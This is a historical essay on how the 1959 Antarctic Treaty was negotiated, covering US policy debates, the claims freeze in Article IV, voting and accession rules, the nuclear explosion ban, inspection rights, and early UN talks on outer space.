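Dulles told the National Security Council that, like the Joint Chiefs, he had at first wanted to exclude the Soviet Union and claim a wide area. He had given up on exclusion because most of the other countries involved would not support it and he saw no way to push the Soviets out without force. He now thought a wide claim would immediately set off conflicting ones. He would be satisfied with a regime that demilitarized the whole area. He admitted that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for military purposes soon, but said he was thinking about the next twenty years or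 more.

Burke, speaking for the Chiefs, cited the poor record of American negotiations with the Russians. He expected the Soviet Union to win the propaganda contest, and perhaps to suggest the same kind of administration for other parts of the world. He called the Soviet claim very weak because Bellingshausen had sailed round the continent without landing. Eisenhower pointed out that Burke had not addressed Dulles's argument that only force could remove a Soviet base. Burke replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were feasible at all.

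The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) suggest that some of the support for the new policy came from an expectation that it would fail. Donald Quarles, the acting Secretary of Defense, said everyone agreed that excluding the Soviets would be desirable but impossible. He also very much doubted that Moscow would accept the terms. If it refused, the Joint Chiefs would have little reason to fear a Soviet voice in administering Antarctica. Quarles insisted that any agreement be enforceable, and warned that the United States would bear most of the cost. Eisenhower foresaw "a very tough inspection problem" if an agreement was reached.

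The council adopted the policy, and Eisenhower approved it as NSC 5804/1. The objectives quoted in Muntean (2025), *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, include preventing military use, guaranteeing freedom of research and access for all countries, and a joint administration by "the countries directly concerned". The policy dropped the aim of keeping enemies out, which had been in the draft of May 1957. A footnote let the United States exclude parts of Antarctica from the arrangement, because Dulles expected trouble over the Antarctic Peninsula. The American negotiators were to reach agreement with the friendly claimants before approaching Moscow.

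Moore argues in *A ‘sort’ of self-denial* (2009) that by inviting the Soviet Union, the United States gave up a goal that many of its officials thought more important, a formal claim that would stop the erosion of the rights its huge expeditions had earned. Moore describes those officials' aims fairly, but it is less clear what a claim would have achieved, since the Soviet Union had built all its stations on land that Australia already claimed.

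### The invitation

The United States sent its note to eleven governments on 2 May 1958, and Eisenhower announced it the next day. In *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (Eisenhower, 1958), he said that the United States wanted the continent open to all nations for scientific and other peaceful activities, under joint administrative arrangements.

Inviting countries based on their part in the IGY made it easier to include the Soviet Union. The United States could invite it because Soviet scientists were working in Antarctica, without conceding that Bellingshausen's voyage had given Russia any rights. This criterion also gave the president a simple answer to critics at home. Muntean quotes an official in the American records who said of the Russians, "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave."

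### Why Moscow accepted

The Soviet embassy had replied by 5 June, judging by the date on a translation from the Soviet press in the same South African papers. Moscow agreed to take part but also considered inviting more countries. Dutt (1958), in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Prime Minister Nehru*, reported that the Soviet government had informally asked what India would think of an invitation. India preferred to take the subject to the UN.

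The invitation gave the Soviet Union what it had asked for in 1950. In June 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a Melbourne newspaper that all interested countries should discuss jurisdiction over any area of international importance. His answers, in the N.Z. Press Association's *Khrushchev on Antarctica*, follow *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* almost word for word. He also denied having asked anyone's permission for Soviet scientists to stay on, and said that an American had proposed continuing the research.

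The Soviet stations were another reason for the invitation. By 1958 the Soviet Union had bases across a large part of Antarctica. In *Red Antarctic* (2009), Irina Gan, a historian who worked in Russian and Australian archives, concludes that the Soviets intended to stay from the day they arrived. She finds that the American attempt to exclude them in 1948 strengthened their resolve to get a foothold, as did the plans for the IGY. The attempt therefore helped to bring about the Soviet presence that later made exclusion impossible.

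The Soviet Union also had little to lose. It had made no territorial claim that it might have to give up, and nobody was asking it to recognize anyone else's. A rule of free access would protect its scientists' right to work wherever they liked, which was what the American analysts thought it wanted most.

A conference on Antarctica also suited Soviet diplomacy that spring. Moscow had announced on 31 March that it was suspending nuclear tests, and it was pressing for a summit with Western leaders, so refusing an invitation to keep a continent peaceful would have been awkward. It is harder to tell how much this mattered, because Soviet motives have to be pieced together largely from public statements, foreign intelligence and the views of a few officials. The American minutes record which officials changed their minds and the reasons they gave.

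Gan's *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year* (2009) shows that those officials did not all agree. She contrasts Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy head of the government, with Mikhail Somov, a polar scientist who helped run the Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute. The government tried to cut back its Antarctic research while it reconsidered its policy in light of the new international proposals, and Somov managed to soften the cuts.

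American intelligence came to the opposite view. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position* (1958), a draft from that November, describes Soviet plans to expand from six stations to eight or nine, including one in the unclaimed sector, where American rights were strongest. According to the draft, Moscow had probably approved the expansion for political reasons, and the Soviet effort used strikingly few resources, with three ships, about 400 people and no more than 20 aircraft. Gan's evidence is better on what the Soviet leadership wanted, because the CIA relied mainly on Soviet announcements, and scientists announce bigger plans than they get to carry out. For example, the station planned for the unclaimed sector was to be named after Bellingshausen, but the Soviet Union opened no station of that name until 1968, and then on an island off the Antarctic Peninsula.

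Accepting the invitation did not commit Moscow to being watched, although Daniels had argued for including it mainly so that others could watch it. The United States soon offered to exchange observers with the other eleven countries' expeditions, and most agreed. The N.Z. Press Association's *United States Proposal* reported in January 1959 that the Soviet Union had declined, after first indicating that it would probably accept.

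## Setting territorial claims aside in Antarctica

The American note of May 1958 already contained the core of the settlement. Governments would keep whatever rights and claims they had, and nobody would make new ones while the treaty lasted. The twelve governments needed another nineteen months to agree on the wording, who else could join, and who would make decisions.

### Sixty meetings before the conference

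Diplomats from the twelve countries began meeting in June 1958 at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, in private, once or twice a week. In *America on the Ice*, Klotz (1990) counts about sixty sessions. Progress was slow at first because the Soviet delegation insisted on discussing only procedure. It also wanted a conference open to any number of countries. Reynolds recalled that the talks were often tedious, and that governments were slow to send instructions that would have let their diplomats compromise.

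Daniels kept circulating substantive proposals anyway. At the 26th meeting, on 11 November 1958, the American delegation submitted draft articles. *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (2009) uses Admiral Dufek's papers to trace the draft treaty's origins to these early sessions.

The Soviet position on claims began to soften in the spring of 1959. Over lunch on 11 May, the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, told Daniels there had been a misunderstanding about the American draft article on rights and claims. Daniels recorded the conversation in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). He thought the similarity of the two governments' positions had impressed the Soviet diplomats, who now seemed willing to look for a formula.

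Menshikov wanted the two governments to clear up their differences before anyone announced a conference. Daniels agreed, but chose not to mention that he also had to stay in close touch with ten other governments. He met Menshikov's staff again on 12 and 14 May. Afterwards he judged that the superpowers disagreed only about how to settle disputes and about *accession*, which means joining a treaty after other states have negotiated and signed it. On 13 May the twelve governments agreed to hold the conference as early as possible in October.

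Other governments also met privately. A cable from the Australian Embassy (1959) reports that on 18 September Daniels showed a draft list of conference subjects to a smaller group known as "the Six".

### Six weeks in Washington

The conference opened on 15 October 1959 and took six weeks, not the two to three that a New Zealand newspaper, The Press (1959), had reported as likely shortly beforehand. The working group had draft articles, although the newspaper had reported that it had prepared ten principles but no draft treaty. On its second day, the conference told its secretary general to circulate the articles. Reynolds says that delegates at first argued about the status of these papers.

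The American delegation arrived with its priorities set. The *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed the terms the United States required before it would sign, including a freeze on the legal position over claims. According to the paper, a treaty was not worth signing without the seven claimants and the Soviet Union. A second list contained terms the delegation should support strongly but could give up if necessary.

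One of the two remaining disagreements with Moscow was fairly easy to end, because compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice was on the United States' list of terms it could give up. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, reports that the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries would not accept compulsory jurisdiction, and that American and British efforts to secure it were "completely unsuccessful". Under Article XI of the Antarctic Treaty, a dispute goes to the court only if every party to it consents.

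### Article IV, clause by clause

Article IV, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, contains the *claims freeze* that the American note had outlined. The three clauses of the article's first paragraph protect different groups of states.

Under clause (a), a party does not renounce rights or claims it has already asserted by joining the treaty. The seven claimants needed this provision, which let a Chilean government, for example, tell voters that it had surrendered nothing. TIME noted that the British called the same peninsula Graham Land, the Chileans O'Higgins Land and the Argentines San Martín Land. All three countries could keep using their own names on their maps.

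Clause (b) does the same for any *basis* of claim, and it mainly served the superpowers. It rules out any "renunciation or diminution" of the grounds for a claim, because a state that promises not to make one might otherwise seem to have abandoned those grounds. It covers the activities of a state's nationals as well as its own, including the flights of Byrd and Ellsworth.

Clause (c) preserves each party's position on whether it recognizes other states' claims. Without it, a claimant might have argued that the United States had accepted the claims as valid by signing a treaty that protected them. France tried to drop this clause on the second day of the conference. *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (Phleger, 1959) records the American reply that the United States would agree to protect the rights of claimants and expected the same protection for states that recognized no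 claims.

The clause stayed in, though the French did not give up easily. In the oral history *Dr. Warren H. Reynolds* (Reynolds, 2003), Reynolds recalls that they flew in a lawyer from Paris, who lectured the whole conference for a morning on what sovereignty is.

Under the second paragraph of Article IV, nothing that anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, or create any rights of sovereignty. The word "denying" means that a claimant can leave a foreign station alone without weakening its claim. The scientists' agreement of 1955 had informally given claimants the same protection.

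The paragraph ends by barring new claims and the enlargement of old ones for as long as the treaty lasts. The seven claimants gave up little, but the United States and the Soviet Union could no longer make the claims they had reserved the right to make.

The freeze on claims began only when the treaty entered into force, on 23 June 1961. Hayton warned in 1960 that the scientists' agreement had lapsed with the International Geophysical Year, so anything governments did from 1 January 1959 until entry into force would get "full credit" towards territorial claims. Klotz thinks that a one-year extension of the research programme prolonged the agreement through 1959. Even if he is right, a new station could still count towards a claim during the almost eighteen months between the end of 1959 and the treaty's entry into force.

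The conference discussed an interim arrangement on 3 November. Phleger reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that Chile opposed it as a provisional treaty that the Chilean parliament would never have ratified. Argentina supported Chile. Australia suggested using the Washington working group for consultation instead, and the twelve countries kept meeting in Washington until the treaty took effect.

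Claims also affected the choice of the treaty's boundary. According to Klotz, the Soviet delegate proposed the Antarctic Convergence, the line where cold southern water meets warmer water. This made sense to biologists, but the line moves, and it encloses islands whose owners wanted them kept out of the dispute over the continent. The delegates chose latitude 60° South, the northern limit of most of the claims. The treaty area includes the South Shetland and South Orkney islands, which the American plan of 1948 had left out.

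The treaty also leaves rights on the high seas within that area untouched, but it doesn't define where the high seas begin. A claimant would say they begin some distance from the coast it claims, while a state that recognizes no claims could say there is no coastal state and so no territorial sea. Phleger later told senators that the conference had deliberately left the point indefinite.

### A station built in 1965

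Suppose the Soviet Union had built a research station in 1965 on the ice shelf at 40° West, where the British and Argentine claims overlap.

| State | What it may still argue | What it may not argue |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | It recognizes neither claim and needs nobody's permission to do research. Bellingshausen's voyage gives it a basis of claim. | The station gives it title to the land, or strengthens its basis of claim. Britain and Argentina lost their title by letting it build. |
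| Britain | The area has been British since its declaration of 1908. | A visit to the station by a British official in 1966 confirms British title. |
| Argentina | The area is Argentine, on the historical and geographical grounds it gave before 1961. | Britain's failure to remove the station proves that Britain does not control the area. |

The Soviet Union would have had to give advance notice of the station. The treaty requires the same notice to every party, so giving it would not have amounted to asking Britain or Argentina for permission.

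A British station built in 1965 does not strengthen Britain's territorial claim against Argentina's. If the Antarctic Treaty later ended and the dispute went to court, the judges would have to disregard the station, as they would an Argentine one. Neither government therefore has a legal reason to build huts next to the other's, as they had done on Deception Island.

Article IV leaves open whose criminal law applies at an Antarctic station. Under Article VIII, inspectors and exchanged scientists answer only to their own country's courts. For everyone else, each government keeps its own position on jurisdiction, and governments that disagree over a case must consult each other immediately. Hayton thought it was unclear what role a claimant country would have if two foreigners fought on land it claimed.

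### Who may join and who decides

At the lunch in May 1959, Menshikov said he did not understand why other interested countries should not join the treaty once the twelve had concluded it. Daniels replied that countries' differing interests made this complicated. The real difficulty was the communist governments that the United States refused to recognize, but neither of them mentioned these.

The largest of these was the government in Beijing. Reynolds remembers the State Department's Far Eastern bureau fighting any clause that would let every country in. Officials there imagined Chinese junks sailing to Antarctica and China then making claims as a world power. He also says this dispute led the department to put Phleger, a well-connected lawyer, above Daniels as head of the delegation. Reynolds was speaking almost forty years later and confused some details, including the number of the article,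 but the written instructions support the substance of his account. They ruled out any clause that would admit states outside both the United Nations and its specialized agencies, or countries with "a merely political interest in Antarctica".

As a compromise, Article XIII opens the treaty to every member of the United Nations, but any other state needs an invitation approved by every party with a vote. Poland, a UN member, had asked unsuccessfully in April 1959 to take part in the conference. It acceded on 8 June 1961, two weeks before the treaty took effect. Beijing could not join without American consent, because the government in Taiwan held China's UN seat.

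Article XIII's test of UN membership let the superpowers avoid naming the governments they were excluding. It also kept out an American ally, West Germany, which belonged to UN agencies but not to the UN itself. The wording in the American instructions would apparently have allowed it in. The People's Republic of China took over China's UN seat in 1971 and joined the treaty in 1983.

Article IX contains the other half of the compromise, which addressed the American worry about countries with only a political interest in Antarctica. Such countries may join the treaty, but only the *consultative parties* take part in decisions. These are the twelve original signatories and any later member that conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition.

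A later member keeps its vote only while it continues to do research in Antarctica, whereas the original twelve keep theirs whether or not they do. This favoured some countries over others with comparable research records. South Africa had a permanent vote because of its weather research on islands. Polish scientists had worked in Antarctica in the 1958–59 season, but Poland did not become a consultative party, with a vote, until 1977.

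The consultative parties meet at intervals to recommend measures to their governments. Myhre notes in *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings* that little is known about the "interim meetings" in Washington that prepared the first two consultative meetings, in Canberra and Buenos Aires. Under Article IX, a measure takes effect only when all the consultative parties that were entitled to attend have approved it, which gives Argentina, Chile and the Soviet Union each a veto. Under the 1948 plan, a two-thirds majority could have outvoted Argentina or Chile on land they considered their own.

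### Twelve ratifications

Argentina and Chile had accepted the 1958 invitation only with reservations, because they feared that any conference might weaken their claims. At the conference, Chile proposed a preamble that mentioned the 1947 Rio Treaty, the defence pact of the American states. Both countries had argued that this pact might oblige the United States to defend their Antarctic interests against Britain, but the United States denied this. Chile agreed to withdraw the reference. Julio Escudero, who had drafted the 1948 standstill plan, was one of the three men who signed the Antarctic Treaty for Chile.

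The treaty could enter into force only after all twelve signatories had ratified it. Britain ratified first, on 31 May 1960. After the Soviet Union ratified on 2 November, only Argentina, Australia and Chile had yet to do so. All three deposited their ratifications on 23 June 1961, and the treaty took effect that day.

Requiring every signatory to ratify let any one government block the treaty, but a lower threshold would have been worse for a freeze on claims. If ten ratifications had been enough, Argentina could have stayed out and kept building stations to strengthen its claim, while Britain had promised not to do the same.

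In the United States, opponents of the treaty thought the country was giving away land, although it had never claimed any. At a Senate hearing in June 1960, Senator Clair Engle of California called for the country to claim 80 per cent of the continent, according to The Press's *Antarctic Treaty* (1960). He also objected that the treaty put the Soviet Union on an equal footing with the United States. Senator Ernest Gruening of Alaska wanted at least to wait for the next president. A week later, The Press (1960) reported that the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty unanimously.

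Reynolds recalls that the Navy lobbied against the treaty without Daniels's knowledge, and that the State Department's own congressional office predicted defeat. That prediction was plausible. On 10 August Engle moved to postpone the treaty until January 1961 and lost by 56 votes to 29, according to Voteview's *86th Congress > Senate > Vote 389* (1960). Consent to a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators voting, so the treaty would have failed by one vote if the same senators had divided the same way on it. But some of those who wanted a delay did not want to defeat the treaty, and the Senate consented to it the same day by 66 votes to 21.

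Engle had a point about what the United States was giving up. Article IV preserved the basis for an American claim but barred the United States from announcing one. It also barred the Soviet Union, which had bases on the continent and could otherwise have answered an American claim with its own.

### The thirty-year mistake

The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. People often say, mistakenly, that it expired or came up for renewal in 1991, because Article XII allows any consultative party to ask for a conference to review the treaty once thirty years have passed. No government asked for one in 1991, and the treaty continued.

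Article XII also sets out how a state can leave. The consultative parties can amend the treaty at any time, but only unanimously. At a review conference, a majority of all the parties present can approve a change, provided that it includes a majority of the consultative parties. The change still takes effect only if every consultative party ratifies it. If that has not happened after two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. Even if governments had called a conference on the first possible day, no state could have left by this route before the middle of 1995.

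Klotz suggests a quicker way to leave the treaty. A government could propose a popular amendment and then refuse to ratify it, since the treaty counts some states that fail to ratify an amendment as having withdrawn. This would not have worked for any of the original twelve, because an amendment cannot take effect without their ratification and a refusal would only have blocked it. Hayton is more accurate in writing that the original signatories had no way to leave for the first thirty years.

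### Postponing the dispute

Critics call Article IV a "non-solution" because it leaves open who owns what. Klotz concedes that they are technically correct, but thinks the article was probably the best the conference could achieve. The failure of earlier alternatives supports his view. A proposal for shared sovereignty had failed in 1948, and Argentina and Chile had kept refusing British offers to take the dispute to court or arbitration until 1955.

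Postponing a dispute usually hurts the side whose position weakens during the wait. Under Article IV, no government's legal position weakens, so each can leave a rival's station alone without harming its own case. The dispute over the peninsula had turned violent because each side thought it had to keep acting like an owner.

The same protection has a drawback, because countries have no reason to drop a claim that cannot weaken. Some diplomats hoped in 1959 that the claims would fade as countries got used to working together, but Klotz found thirty years later that a few claimants still held firmly to theirs.

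If the treaty ended, a court would have to ignore every station built since 1961 when judging territorial claims, but the stations would still be there, and a government that had run one for decades would be hard to remove. Article XII reduces this danger a little. Under it, a government could leave only after a review conference and an amendment that failed to take effect, so the others would have about four years to respond.

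## Banning weapons in Antarctica and inspecting for them

The claims freeze removed the main reason Argentina, Britain and Chile had for sending forces to Antarctica, but the superpowers were worried about missiles. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, writes that Washington led the negotiations partly because it feared the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica. Hayton cites a 1959 article in *Missiles and Rockets* about the Soviet bases and the danger of missiles launched from submarines. No government had yet put such weapons in Antarctica, so nobody had to dismantle a base or check that a rival had dismantled one. The treaty only had to keep weapons out, which CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* calls "non-armament".

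### What Article I bans

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty allows states to use Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives examples. Papers Past's *Peaceful Purposes Only*, a newspaper summary of the new treaty, lists these as military bases and fortifications, manoeuvres, and the testing of any type of weapon. Because these are only examples, a government cannot justify a military measure, such as stationing missiles, on the grounds that the article does not mention it.

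The second paragraph of Article I lets governments use military personnel and equipment for research or "any other peaceful purpose". The United States needed this because its navy ran its expeditions. According to the State Department's position paper, the United States would not sign a treaty that ruled out such use, but it could accept one that did not expressly permit it. The Press wrote in June 1960 that the Americans got the clause after "prolonged resistance" from the Soviet Union.

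Little of that resistance remained when Daniels had lunch with Menshikov in May 1959. Daniels said that other countries also relied on their armed forces, and that he now wanted the clause to cover all peaceful purposes, not just science. Menshikov said this seemed new. Daniels answered that soldiers might be useful as inspectors, and the State Department's record shows no objection from the ambassador.

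American officers had worried about the wording since January 1958. Admiral Burke wanted a careful definition of "demilitarization", because armed forces can quickly convert an airfield to military use. General Eddleman suggested "non-militarization" instead, meaning that nobody would use Antarctica for "purely military purposes". According to the State Department's minutes, Daniels thought this was probably better.

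The choice of word mattered because demilitarizing an area can mean removing everything that armed forces could use, which would have required closing the navy's airfield at McMurdo. Eddleman's definition depended instead on how people used the airfield.

Article I uses neither word. It follows Eddleman in judging by use, but it is stricter than his phrase. An airfield used for supply flights on most days and bomber patrols on others would not be purely military, but the patrols would still break the treaty. The drawback of judging by use is that somebody has to work out what a soldier or a runway is there for. Critics at the Senate hearings feared that the clause on military personnel would make the ban easier to evade. The Press replied that they had forgotten their own government asked for the clause.

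### The dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions

Before the conference, the twelve governments had agreed to keep nuclear weapons and weapons tests out of Antarctica. The United States still wanted to allow "peaceful nuclear explosions" for engineering or research. Since 1957 its Atomic Energy Commission had been studying whether such explosions could dig harbours and canals, in Project Plowshare. American officials argued that the explosions might one day help science in Antarctica too, according to Musto's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions* in Americas Quarterly.

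Four days into the conference, Argentina surprised the other delegations by proposing to ban every nuclear explosion because of the danger of fallout. This was probably on 19 October, the day Phleger expected the committee on peaceful uses to start work. The Argentine foreign ministry said that public opinion at home left it little choice. American officials suspected that diplomats who sided with the opposition wanted to embarrass President Arturo Frondizi before an election, since he seemed willing to accept peaceful explosions. Other southern countries liked the idea, and New Zealand added a ban on dispersing radioactive waste.

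By 3 November Argentina had moved towards the American position. With Australia, it proposed that no state should set off a non-military nuclear explosion or dispose of fissionable waste in Antarctica "except after prior notice to and consultation among" the parties. This required consultation but not consent, so a government could have listened to everyone's objections and gone ahead. Phleger's report of that day's meeting gives four delegations' positions:

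| Delegation | First choice | What else it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A full ban | No article on the subject |
| Argentina | A full ban | The joint text with Australia |
| Chile | A ban on all nuclear testing | Use of atomic energy, if every party approved |
| New Zealand | A full ban | In order: explosions by unanimous consent, the joint text, or leaving the matter to the consultative parties |

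The Soviet delegation wanted to end the sentence at "Antarctica", which would have turned the joint text into a full ban on nuclear explosions. It argued that allowing some explosions would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. This was a reasonable point, because a nuclear device for digging a harbour works like a bomb. If some expeditions could lawfully bring such devices, an inspector who found one at a station could not tell whether it broke the treaty, but under a full ban nobody would have a lawful reason to bring one.

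But the Soviet Union would also have accepted a treaty with no article on explosions, which would have left peaceful ones lawful. The pressure on the United States therefore came mainly from the southern countries. Musto reports that this was the last issue the conference settled and that it could have wrecked the treaty. The United States eventually accepted a full ban.

Moore thinks Washington gave way because it feared the conference would fail and hand Moscow a propaganda victory. Musto puts more weight on what Washington stood to gain: a propaganda victory of its own, a continent without Soviet missiles, and a way to stop communist China from gaining a foothold there outside any rules. On either account, Washington wanted a treaty more than it wanted the explosions. The State Department's position paper supports this, since it doesn't list nuclear explosions among its conditions for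 signing or its lesser aims. However, it was only one of fifteen papers attached to the delegation's instructions.

Musto's explanation fits that paper better, because its first two conditions were peaceful use and inspection, and the United States would have lost both if the conference had failed. Moore's better explains the timing. Washington had wanted to keep Soviet missiles out since 1958, but its risk of being blamed for a failure was greatest when only one issue remained.

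The United States conceded slightly less than Musto suggests in saying that it "capitulated". Article V bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica, but its second paragraph allows the ban to change. If all the consultative parties join an international agreement on nuclear energy, the rules of that agreement apply in Antarctica too. At the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States had already proposed an article allowing peaceful explosions. The Eisenhower Library's *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959), written the day after the signing, shows that officials expected such rules to apply in Antarctica if the parties consented. Eisenhower described the ban as "pending general international agreement".

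This change was unlikely because all twelve countries had to join the other agreement, so any one of them could keep the ban in place by staying out. The Geneva talks led in 1963 to a treaty that prohibited weapons tests and peaceful nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. France never joined it, and the Antarctic ban has stayed in force.

Article V does not ban nuclear power, but it does ban disposing of radioactive waste in Antarctica. The United States ran a reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. According to Americas Quarterly, the reactor was defective and contaminated more than 12,000 tons of soil. The Americans later shipped the soil out and buried it north of Los Angeles.

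### Who may inspect, and where

Article VII sets out the inspection system in five steps:

1. A consultative party names its observers, who must be its own nationals, and sends their names to the other consultative parties. It also tells them when an appointment ends.
2. The observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They need no permission from the country that runs a station or from a country that claims the land.
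3. They may inspect all stations, installations and equipment. They may also inspect ships and aircraft, but only where these are loading or unloading cargo or people in Antarctica.
4. Any consultative party may observe any area from the air at any time.
5. Every party, with or without a vote, gives the others advance notice of its expeditions, its occupied stations, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

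A party must also give notice of any expedition that sets out from its territory. If a private French expedition sailed from Tasmania, both Australia and France would have to report it. Hayton expected the paperwork to "keep many hands busy" in foreign offices and navy departments. The notices were still useful because observers could compare what they found at a station with what its government had declared. A government may send twenty soldiers to drive tractors for peaceful purposes, but if it had not declared them, it would have to explain why.

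The observers work for their own governments and inspect other countries' stations. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* contrasts this system with the nuclear agency's use of international teams. National teams suited countries that did not trust each other, since no shared body could block an inspection or soften its report. But a country without ships or aircraft of its own would struggle to use its right to inspect. When the United States first sent observers, in January 1964, it had the means to send two teams at once, one of them with an interpreter.

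### Why Moscow opened its stations

In January 1959 the Soviet Union declined to exchange observers, but by 28 April its embassy had agreed with Daniels that both governments could probably accept a treaty that set no limit on the number of observers. At the lunch two weeks later, Menshikov foresaw no major difficulty over inspection. The two governments had therefore largely settled the issue five months before the conference opened.

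The Soviet government was much less willing to allow inspections on its own territory. In 1955 it had rejected Open Skies, Eisenhower's proposal that each superpower let the other photograph it from the air. At Geneva in 1959 it was trying to minimize inspections on Soviet soil.

Menshikov didn't explain the difference, but there were several likely reasons. The Soviet Union had few secrets in Antarctica, where an American meteorologist, Gordon Cartwright, had spent the winter of 1957 at its Mirny station. Foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union could have found out how few long-range missiles the country had, while inspectors in Antarctica would mostly find tractors and weather instruments. Moscow would also get the right to inspect American stations.

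Sovereignty did not prevent inspections either. The Soviet Union claimed no part of Antarctica, so it could admit an American inspector to its Vostok station without admitting him to Soviet territory. The choice was harder for countries that claimed territory there, but under Article IV nobody could later use a British inspection of a Chilean base, for example, as evidence against Chile's claim.

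Both superpowers had to consider the precedent the treaty might set. Musto found that the Eisenhower administration at first liked the idea that arms control in Antarctica would have no effect on wider disarmament talks. Phleger later argued nearly the opposite to Congress. He said that the inspections would give the United States practical experience, and that the country would lose credibility if it rejected this treaty while demanding verified arms control elsewhere. The Soviet Union had reason to dislike a precedent for inspection, but it could argue that an empty continent was a special case.

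Raymond Arnaudo, who later directed polar affairs at the State Department, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Treaty Supports International Cooperation* that the negotiators had included open inspection because "no one was quite sure what was going to happen in the Antarctic". His explanation fits the American position, but it does not explain why the secretive Soviet government agreed.

### What observers could find in the 1960s

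According to Time's *Disarming the Penguins*, any signatory could send an observer anywhere in Antarctica "to look at anything". The US Navy soon wanted an exception for classified papers. In October 1961 it told the State Department that the USS *Arneb* was carrying some to Antarctica, and asked what to do if foreign observers came aboard. Owen (1961), in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, proposed that observers could confirm that the items were papers but not read them. He called this one of the first instances of "inspection law". If the other governments took the same view, observers could examine a station's equipment but not read its orders.

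A large violation would still have been hard to hide. Nearly everything at an Antarctic station comes in by ship or aircraft, mostly during a short summer, and observers had the right to watch the unloading. A missile battery would have needed crews, fuel and heavy equipment, which an aircraft could have photographed. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere would have spread fallout that laboratories in other countries could detect. Detecting a small underground explosion was less certain, since scientists at Geneva were still arguing in late 1959 over how to tell such explosions from earthquakes.

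Smaller violations were easier to conceal. Inland stations were cut off for most of the year, so a visit in January could not show what people had done there in July. The treaty did not require observers to announce a visit, but they had to arrive by ship or aircraft and could rarely surprise a station. Some lawful research was also useful to armed forces. Gravity measurements, for example, help to aim long-range missiles, and an observer who found a gravity meter could not tell who would use the results.

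The largest gap was that inspection helped little against the missile submarines that had worried Australian ministers and American journalists. Observers had no right to inspect a ship at sea, and Musto notes that maritime law lets vessels carry nuclear weapons through these waters.

Inspection also could not remove Burke's worry about airfields. An observer could confirm that a runway was serving a research station on the day of the visit, but bombers might use it a month later. Other governments would find out only if someone went back or flew over.

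## Choosing a UN forum and a voting rule for space

Twelve governments settled the future of Antarctica in private talks. India, which had tried to put the continent on the UN agenda in 1956, was not among them. For outer space, by contrast, the UN General Assembly set up a committee in December 1958, while diplomats in Washington were still arguing over Antarctic procedure. The superpowers then spent three years disputing the committee's membership and how it should make decisions.

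### Why a closed conference would not do

For the Antarctic talks, Eisenhower had invited the countries that did IGY research there. That test could not have produced a short list for space. According to *The exclusive making of space law* (Van Eijk, 2025), 80 per cent of UN members had taken part in the IGY. Satellites also passed over nearly all of them.

Van Eijk's article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, which uses records from 18 archives, traces the American choice of the UN to two recent experiences. India's attempt to raise Antarctica at the UN suggested that managing a discussion there was easier than preventing one. The 1958 conference on the law of the sea, attended by about 90 states, had shown that a large open meeting was hard to control. A small UN committee with a limited task avoided both problems.

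In 1956 the legal commission of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, suggested that it might regulate space. American officials feared that a civil aviation agency would put their spy satellites at risk, and they persuaded its president to drop the subject.

Using the UN also kept out the government in Beijing, which had no seat there, as a Bulgarian delegate complained in 1961. Working through the UN looked better than working through a group of Western countries, too. According to a British minute from that year, Richard Gardner of the State Department said that Washington wanted to exploit space mainly with other Western countries, and to "legitimize it by bringing it under the UN umbrella". The minute is a second-hand report of one official's view, but other American papers that van Eijk quotes are similar in tone.

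The Soviet Union had asked for a UN debate first, in March 1958, in a proposal that also demanded the closing of foreign military bases. It wanted a UN space agency. Western governments thought it was too early for an agency and preferred a committee to study the problems, according to the press report *Use of Outer Space*. So both superpowers wanted to use the UN but disagreed about how much influence each would have there.

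### Eighteen seats and five absentees

By late November 1958 the two sides largely agreed on the committee's tasks. The Western draft had adopted three from the Soviet draft: continuing the IGY's space research, exchanging information and coordinating national programmes. They still disagreed about the committee's membership. The United Nations' *Question of the Peaceful Use of Outer Space* (1958) lists the eleven states the Soviet Union proposed and the eighteen named in the Western draft.

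Moscow called its principle *parity*, a balance that would prevent the other side from outvoting it. In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, the US State Department instructed its diplomats to firmly oppose parity and expect a serious fight. Moscow made a further approach through Swedish diplomats, but a later State Department telegram shows that officials still did not expect Moscow to accept less than parity.

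On 24 November the Assembly's First Committee, which handles political and security questions and includes every UN member, approved the list of eighteen by 51 votes to 9, with 21 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies cast all nine votes against. India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) abstained, although both were on the list. They and Burma had proposed asking the superpowers to agree on an approach. That motion lost by 25 votes to 14, with its three sponsors abstaining.

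The Assembly adopted the Western text on 13 December as Resolution 1348, *Question of the peaceful use of outer space* (United Nations, 1958). Its preamble invoked the UN Charter's article on the "sovereign equality" of members, which Poland later cited against the way the Americans wanted to run the committee.

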